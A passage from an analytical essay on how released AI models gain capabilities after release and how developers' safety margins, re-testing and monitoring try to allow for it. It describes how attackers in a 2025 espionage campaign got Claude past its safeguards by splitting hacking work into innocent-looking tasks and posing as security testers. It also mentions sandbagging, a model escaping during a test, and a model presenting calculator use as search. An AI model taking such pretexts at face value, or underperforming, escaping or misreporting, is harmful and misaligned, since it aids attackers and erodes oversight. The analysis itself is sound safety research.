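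The defender's argument is strongest for an old open-weight model that many people have modified. No provider filters their requests, and they have had years to try new methods on it. If thousands of people have fine-tuned such a model for related tasks and found no way to improve it, the model is much less likely to have a large hidden ability.

A few months of public use is not enough to make up for weak testing, however. Fine-tuning nearly doubled the mathematics score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model four months after its release, using examples from a teacher model that didn't exist at its release. A better teacher might improve an older model in the same way. By the time a model has a long enough record to be reassuring, an attacker can usually download a stronger one.

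### The limits of the underlying model

A second objection is that prompts and scaffolds can't turn a weak model into a strong one. In the 2022 arithmetic experiments, adding one sentence to the prompt greatly improved the large models' results but barely helped the small ones. If the underlying model is limited enough, people can keep improving the software around it without creating a serious danger.

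Goemans and colleagues partly agree, saying that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully extend what AI can do. An exception was Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a strong model tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It was the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown, exploitable software flaw.

They reply that cheaper access to an ability can increase the danger even if the best systems don't improve, because more people can cause harm. Suppose ten groups could use AI to carry out a certain attack, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of trying it and succeeding. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about 1%. If a cheap scaffold lets 1,000 groups carry out the attack, each with the same 0.1% chance, the total chance rises to about 63%, even though the most capable group can do no more than before.

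Goemans and colleagues give two examples of weaker models catching up through extra test-time compute. A new technique raised Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to the level of larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. These results cover selected benchmarks, and neither shows that a small model can match a large one at dangerous work. But they show why a limit on the best hosted model is a poor guide to what people can do with open-weight models.

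The reply doesn't apply if no scaffold or budget could get the model through the attack, because giving that model to 1,000 groups instead of ten adds no risk of that attack. But a clean record doesn't show the limit of what the model can do, so someone has to try to reach that limit in order to estimate it.

The limit can also matter less for complex scaffolds than for simple ones. Goemans and colleagues argue that basic tools help less as models improve, while complex systems of agents can help more because a better model uses them better. They give the 2025 espionage campaign as an example, but it doesn't measure the effect. If they are right, a complex scaffold that added little to last year's model could add much more to this year's.

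### Whether small incidents come first

Scott Alexander's argument that small disasters precede large ones only requires AI abilities to improve gradually enough that people see modest harm, and respond, before catastrophic harm becomes possible. The public doesn't have to find a model's limits in advance.

The trend in hacking ability gives this some support. In testimony published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Meserole (2026) notes that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used hacking benchmark. He says this result fit long-term trends and was not a sudden jump.

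Misuse has also grown in steps. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that in March 2025 hackers were copying text to and from a chatbot to build malware or phishing messages. After Anthropic released Claude Code, they used it to write code faster. By September, his team was seeing the most autonomous misuse it had found.

Google observed a similar progression. Google's Royal Hansen testified at a December 2025 hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), that government-backed hackers had until recently used AI mainly for routine tasks such as research and troubleshooting. Over the previous year, Google had begun to find malware that used a language model during an attack, for example to rewrite its own code.

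These trends combine new models with better ways of using them, so smooth progress from one model to the next doesn't show that a single model's abilities emerge smoothly as people improve its scaffold. In the 20-step attack described earlier, small gains in reliability produced a sudden rise in completed attacks. The objection therefore depends on whether anyone who can act on the earlier, failed attempts can see them.

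### The 2025 espionage campaign

The campaign that Klein described is the best public test of this. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

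The attackers built software that divided each operation into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Most of the tools were open-source programs that security professionals also use. The attackers themselves mainly built the software that connected these programs to the model and tracked its progress.

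Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, including surveying networks, finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that, by a preliminary estimate, the model under one human operator did the work of a ten-person team.

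Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operation. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Graham testified that most attempted break-ins failed and that the campaign used no fundamentally new techniques.

Several outside experts doubted Anthropic's account of the cyberattack. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the security researcher Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", and that Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for not publishing technical traces that would help others recognise the attack. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe that the attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, the experts thought Anthropic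 had probably played down the human contribution. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence.

Other researchers questioned how much the AI had added. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, a news summary, reports their view that agents still needed human help with multi-step tasks and were little better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools. The 80% to 90% figure doesn't show whether they are right, because it measures the share of the work, not its difficulty. Older programs can also scan a network with little human effort.

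Tentler asks why attackers would get better results than everyone else, which is the objection most relevant to elicitation. One possible answer is that attackers may be able to tolerate more failure. An ordinary user wants one particular job done, while a group with 30 targets can profit from a few successes. That would explain how an unreliable model could be useful to attackers even if they had no unusual skill at eliciting its abilities.

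Guru and colleagues give more weight to the scaffold. They found that the group used 30 recognised hacking techniques, while the median attacker in their data used 16 and several low-risk attackers used more than 30. They think the group stood out for how its software linked the techniques together. They work for Anthropic and devised the risk scale themselves, and nobody has published a comparison of the same operation with and without the scaffold. The campaign is good evidence that outsiders can build a system around a released model and use it to do harm, but it doesn't show how much the system added.

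The campaign offers evidence both for and against the objection. The harm was limited, the errors were visible, and Anthropic warned the public within about two months, as one would expect if the objection were right. But Graham testified that the company was able to detect the attackers within two weeks of their first confirmed offensive activity because they had to use its systems. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, Anthropic would have seen nothing. Victims might still have noticed a break-in, but they would have had much more trouble telling that an AI system was responsible.

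People also had little time to act on the warning. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the methods used in this campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available software reproduced much of the scaffold. Anthropic cautions that it publishes its most notable cases, not typical misuse, so its report doesn't show how common such attacks have become, but it does support the premise that stronger elicitation becomes easy and spreads.

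A warning in one field may also be of little use in another. For example, a year of hacking incidents provides little evidence of how close anyone has come to designing a pathogen with a model's help.

### Which 2026 incidents count as evidence

Several widely reported incidents of 2026 don't show that the public got more out of a released model than people could at its release, because they involved unreleased models or happened during developers' own tests. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during an OpenAI test. Such incidents can still be serious evidence about what AI systems can do and how well developers contain them.

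The misuse in Anthropic's September report is more relevant, because outsiders were using Claude models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines. But the report doesn't compare what people achieved with the same weights at different dates. Neither do Guru and colleagues, who found that the share of attackers they rated medium-risk or higher rose from about 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study. Better elicitation may explain some of the increase, but so may newer models and, as they acknowledge, improved detection.

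### What would count against a latent capability

If every failed test can be blamed on poor elicitation, the claim that a model has a latent capability can never be refuted. This objection is correct when the claim has no limits, because somebody might always discover a better prompt, and a developer can't be expected to rule that out.

The claim becomes testable once it specifies a task, a budget and a date. For example, someone might predict that within two years outsiders with $10,000 will get a particular model to complete a 20-hour network exercise in at least half their attempts. If capable people try with that budget and fail, the prediction is wrong. Someone who made many such predictions and was usually wrong should expect smaller gains in future.

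A flat compute curve is one reason to lower the estimate. Models stopped improving on HealthBench within 16,000 tokens, so there is little reason to think that millions more would have helped in the same set-up. On AISI's hacking tasks, by contrast, success was still rising at 50 million tokens. A curve that is flat at zero can mislead, because a model may be getting closer to success without ever completing the task. Testers could check for this by counting the steps it completes. A flat curve is also evidence only about the scaffold used in the test.

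Fine-tuning that fails to bring out an ability can be stronger evidence that the model lacks it, especially when the training had good examples and a reliable way to check answers. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the same training would find an ability that was there. Testers can estimate this by hiding abilities in other models, as the password-lock experiments did, and counting how many the training recovers.

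Suppose a method recovers 80% of comparable hidden abilities, and an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular latent capability. If the method doesn't find it, the estimate should fall to about 17%. If a second, independent method with the same recovery rate doesn't find it either, the estimate should fall to about 4%. If each method recovered only 10% of such abilities, two failures would leave the estimate at about 45%. Deliberately hidden abilities may be easier to recover than natural ones, so a method that recovers 80% of them in these experiments could recover a much smaller share in an ordinary model.

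To look for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose, Redwood Research suggests checking whether its results follow the trend set by earlier models and whether it does better on easy problems than on hard ones. Failing easy tasks while passing harder ones of the same kind would be suspicious, and an ordinary pattern is some evidence against deliberate failure. Redwood adds that this method works poorly for abilities whose normal level is hard to predict.

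Years of outside effort without improvement should count too, provided people were trying to improve the relevant ability and would have reported a success. Testers could check this by applying the best methods of late 2026 to open-weight models from early 2025. They should compare the results with what the best methods of early 2025 achieved on the same tasks at the same cost. If the old models improved only slightly, developers would have good reason to expect small gains from today's models on similar work. If they improved a great deal, people were using much less than the models could do when the models built up their clean records in 2025.

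## Safety margins, re-testing and monitoring after release

A developer must decide whether to release a model before anyone knows how much more people will later be able to do with it. The developer can allow for later gains by setting its warning threshold below the capability level it considers dangerous. It can also retest the model periodically after release with newer techniques, monitor what outsiders achieve with it, and respond to new discoveries.

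A safety margin protects from the day of release, but its size is a guess. Re-testing replaces the guess with a measurement, though a dangerous technique may circulate for months before the next test. Monitoring can shorten that delay if the people who find the technique publish it or use it on a service the developer can observe.

### A margin in numbers

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included a sixfold buffer between a model and the danger level. Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. For example, three times the computation with algorithms three times as efficient gives nine times the effective compute. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes how the company later dropped the buffer.

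Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute when testers use today's methods. A sixfold buffer puts the warning threshold at 10 units. If someone later finds a technique that improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, a released model at 10 units performs like one at 50, which is still below the danger level. If the technique is equivalent to a ninefold increase, as Davidson and colleagues estimated for chain-of-thought prompting on PaLM, the same model performs like one at 90, and the buffer is too small.

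Meanwhile, the developer is training a successor. Anthropic's policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Under that rule, the successor could reach 40 units before its next full test.

| Later gain, as a multiple of training compute | Released model at 10 units | Successor at 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Equivalent to 14: holds | Equivalent to 56: holds |
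| 5 | Equivalent to 50: holds | Equivalent to 200: fails |
| 9 | Equivalent to 90: fails | Equivalent to 360: fails |
| 20 | Equivalent to 200: fails | Equivalent to 800: fails |

The AI Security Institute cites research estimating that the gains from elicitation are equivalent to multiplying training compute by five to twenty. A sixfold buffer covers only the bottom of that range. Those estimates may be too high for recent models, which already reason at length by default. But even two techniques that each gave a threefold gain would exceed the buffer if their effects multiplied, because the combined gain would be ninefold.

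A margin wide enough to cover a twentyfold gain would require the alarm to go off at 3 units, and the developer would then restrict many models that nobody could have made dangerous. Even that margin wouldn't cover every case. Goemans and colleagues cite evidence that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with a general requirement to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect its models. It said the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. On the policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) also lists where it fell short in the first year. Its tests in one field were not designed to establish the buffer, and some tests left out basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting or taking the best of several answers.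 Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal.

It had also finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed elicitation. A careful test twice a year may find more than a hurried one every quarter, but it leaves a longer gap between checks.

### A margin based on a forecast

In its late 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated how far OpenAI's models might advance over the next six months and compared the result with its threshold for concern. The model's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes. METR combined the uncertainty in that figure with the uncertainty in past growth rates and took a value near the top of the combined range, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered even a 20-hour time horizon too short for a model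 to automate AI research or survive on its own as a rogue system.

Twenty hours is about 7.4 times the measured time horizon. Expected progress accounted for a factor of 5, which left a factor of about 1.5 for everything else. That is much less than the sevenfold rise in time horizon that AISI found when it raised its token limit. But METR had already tested the model with a generous token budget, so a similar jump was unlikely on these tasks.

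Agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on METR's tasks, which gave METR another reason for confidence. But it relied on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this, and it warned that an algorithmic breakthrough could invalidate the forecast.

### What developers have promised

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets no numerical margin and prescribes no elicitation method, although Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case that its models are risky. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers all its publicly available models, with test results and other evidence. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal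 model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

Those triggers concern new models. If outsiders found a much better scaffold for an old one, Anthropic could wait for the next regular report, and the policy doesn't require it to repeat the old tests with the new scaffold. Outside review is required only when a report covers models that have crossed the policy's threshold for automated research and leaves out important information, or when Anthropic's oversight trust asks for it. In most cases, Anthropic decides whether it tried hard enough. The policy also comes with a public list of safety goals, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out are not hard commitments.

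OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to measure "the full extent of model capabilities" before release and during development. Testers are supposed to approximate what a determined attacker could extract, using the best available scaffolds, a version of the model that rarely refuses and, if OpenAI plans to publish the weights, fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues did something similar with gpt-oss. The framework sets no general numerical margin, but if a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI must either overcome the underperformance or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. The framework also calls for a new assessment when OpenAI significantly changes how it offers an existing model, such as by publishing its weights.

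The framework defines its highest level for hacking, Critical, partly by what a model can do with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company first suspected Astra might reach this level, then concluded after more evaluations that it did "with the right tools and access". Evaluators could have missed this if they had only tested the model without tools.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped in the July incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that by November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings and requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. OpenAI's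 separate Frontier Governance Framework applies the company's approach to specific regulatory duties.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to re-test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 version instead relied on alert thresholds, which should be set so that a model can't reach a critical level between an alert and the next tests. Google said it would try to test models with suitable scaffolding, but it gave no standard size for the gap between the alert and the critical level.

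The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses capability gains after release most directly. Signatories must include a safety margin for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, though they choose its size. They must elicit capabilities as well as realistic attackers could. They must also update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially, for example through new tools or more computation during use, and generally every six months for their most capable models. Goemans and colleagues cite the code's monitoring duty as a sign that rules are beginning to cover models after release.

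| Text | Elicitation | Numerical margin | What prompts a new look at a released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No set method | None since 2024 | A report every three to six months |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Approximates a determined attacker | None | A significant change in how OpenAI offers the model |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Suitable scaffolding | None, but an early alert | Regular tests, with no fixed interval |
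| EU Code, July 2025 | Matches realistic attackers | Compulsory, but of no set size | Material changes, and usually every six months |

None of these texts states how large a gain the developer should expect. To judge whether a margin is wide enough, a reader needs the developer's test results, the elicitation methods used to get them, and the developer's estimate of what could still improve.

### Who answers for a modified model

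The duties above fall on the companies that train frontier models. Someone who modifies a released model usually has far fewer duties, because lawmakers have used training compute to decide whom to cover.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most of the fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' survey used less than 1%. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a Qwen model used 9 to 13 billion tokens, while a third of even a two-trillion-token training run would be about 670 billion, at least fifty times as many.

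California's SB 53, from September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, but the law imposes duties only on developers who use that much computation themselves. The Qwen distillation took at most about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, which is roughly 1/40,000 of the threshold.

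The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act in December on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law. Even under the June version, a distillation on the scale of DeepSeek's, at roughly $10,000, would have fallen well below the limit.

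Scaffolds and larger compute budgets involve no training, so a person could improve a model greatly without using any computation that counts toward these thresholds. Wei and colleagues' $36 hacking agent got its largest gain from rewriting prompts.

There is a good case for high thresholds, because thousands of people fine-tune models for harmless purposes, and reporting duties would burden them while doing little to stop a criminal. But if the law exempts cheap modifications, only the original developer has to allow for them.

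### What a particular attacker could achieve

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call improvements that don't come from the underlying model or its standard training "non-model gains". They distinguish three kinds:

- Inference gain comes from spending more computation when the model is used.
- Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose.
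- Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer lacks, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

They expect other sources to become important. Models in robots could act physically, and interactions among many deployed systems could produce effects that testing a single model would not reveal. Models may also learn continually while in use, which would make a clean record even harder to interpret because the weights would change as the record accumulated.

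No developer can test every combination of these gains. Goemans and colleagues therefore favour asking "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" A developer might ask what one skilled programmer with $1,000 could get a model to do in a month, and what a criminal group with $1 million could get it to do in a year. The $1,000 would pay for about a hundred of the $10 hacking runs in AISI's tests. It would also cover the $14 of computing for the fine-tuning run that improved Qwen, though not necessarily preparing the data.

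Anthropic's policy already describes some attackers in this way. One threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Neither specifies a length of time, which matters because techniques improve and tokens get cheaper, so work that costs a million dollars at release may later be affordable to a lone programmer.

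Besides an attacker's budget, AISI considers whether they know how to apply elicitation techniques and have enough expertise in the field to write good prompts and judge the answers. A biologist with no programming experience and a programmer who knows no biology could get quite different results from the same model and budget.

AISI's testers follow a checklist that has them set a baseline, run a pilot study, look for gross failures in the set-up, and record negative as well as positive results so that colleagues don't repeat the same experiments. They also have to use enough tokens for the test to be informative. AISI found that success on hacking tasks was still rising at 50 million tokens, so a developer can infer little from a failure at 2 million about what an attacker could do with more. AISI hopes that elicitation experiments can also serve as forecasts, since what testers achieve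 today with great effort may indicate what others will soon achieve with less.

Goemans and colleagues consider inference gain the most promising to forecast, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between computation and performance. Gains from scaffolds are harder to extrapolate, and it is difficult even to establish how much restricted assets add today.

Their proposals for monitoring are practical. Developers could follow agent leaderboards, GitHub, research papers and social media, and re-test a model when a new technique appears. Following these sources would have alerted a developer to Poetiq's results within days. It wouldn't reveal a scaffold that an attacker kept private, so they also suggest sharing threat intelligence.

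They would give some responsibility to companies that build on other people's models. If a coding assistant is much more capable than the model inside it, the assistant's maker is in the best position to test it. Cloud providers could look for suspicious patterns of computation, although Goemans and colleagues doubt that the heavy use behind an attack would stand out from legitimate work. These proposals come from a position paper, which acknowledges the objection that spreading effort across so many measures too early could produce an inefficient patchwork. The paper offers no evidence of how well any of the proposals would work.

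### Simulating a release in advance

OpenAI has tried to predict, before releasing a model, how it will behave in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same check to real conversations.

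The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts across all types of misbehaviour were no more accurate overall than assuming that it would misbehave as often as the previous model.

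Williams and colleagues made their largest error in predicting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

One advantage of the method over conventional tests is that its simulated conversations are harder to distinguish from real use. A detector built to tell the two apart recognised at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of conventional tests. It classed only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% of real conversations it classed that way. A model that can't tell it is being tested has less opportunity to behave differently from how it would in real use.

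But the forecast depends on how people use the models now. Most of the experiments left out business accounts, conversations with attachments, Codex and the API, which outside programmers use to connect OpenAI's models to their own software. Those programmers are among the people most likely to build a new scaffold. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden, large change in what a model has access to.

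They also tried the method on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. A language model simulated the tools, using copies of the original code and records of past tool calls. Another model, asked to pick the real run from each pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So the method can probably be extended to agents, though it would still start from what people were already asking those agents to do.

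Simulated deployment can also miss rare failures. A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. In effect, the simulation gives a developer a record of ordinary use before release instead of after it, and that record can miss the same kinds of failures.

### Why re-testing cannot recall open weights

When a re-test reveals a dangerous ability in a hosted model, the developer can restrict access, add filters, withdraw the model or stop work on a successor. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI could do this because it controlled the computers the models were on.

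If a model's weights are public, re-testing it doesn't affect the copies people already have. Suppose a developer tests every six months and a dangerous technique appears at a random time between tests. A hosted model would be exposed for three months on average, plus the developer's response time, while an open-weight model would be exposed for as long as anyone kept a copy worth using.

Re-testing an open model can still help other people prepare. A developer could warn software companies about the flaws the model can now find, or decide not to publish a stronger successor. Goemans and colleagues describe defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. The US government's AI Action Plan, for example, requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers with robust screening. Cloud companies might also detect some misuse of open models on rented hardware,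 though privacy law and the scale of the task may prevent this. They can't see what people run on their own machines.

For published weights, the only safeguard is the safety margin, which the developer has to set before release. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss covered only the methods available in August 2025. To allow for later methods, OpenAI would have had to estimate how much they might add to the model's capabilities over the years people would keep using it, and publish the model only if the total still fell below the danger level.
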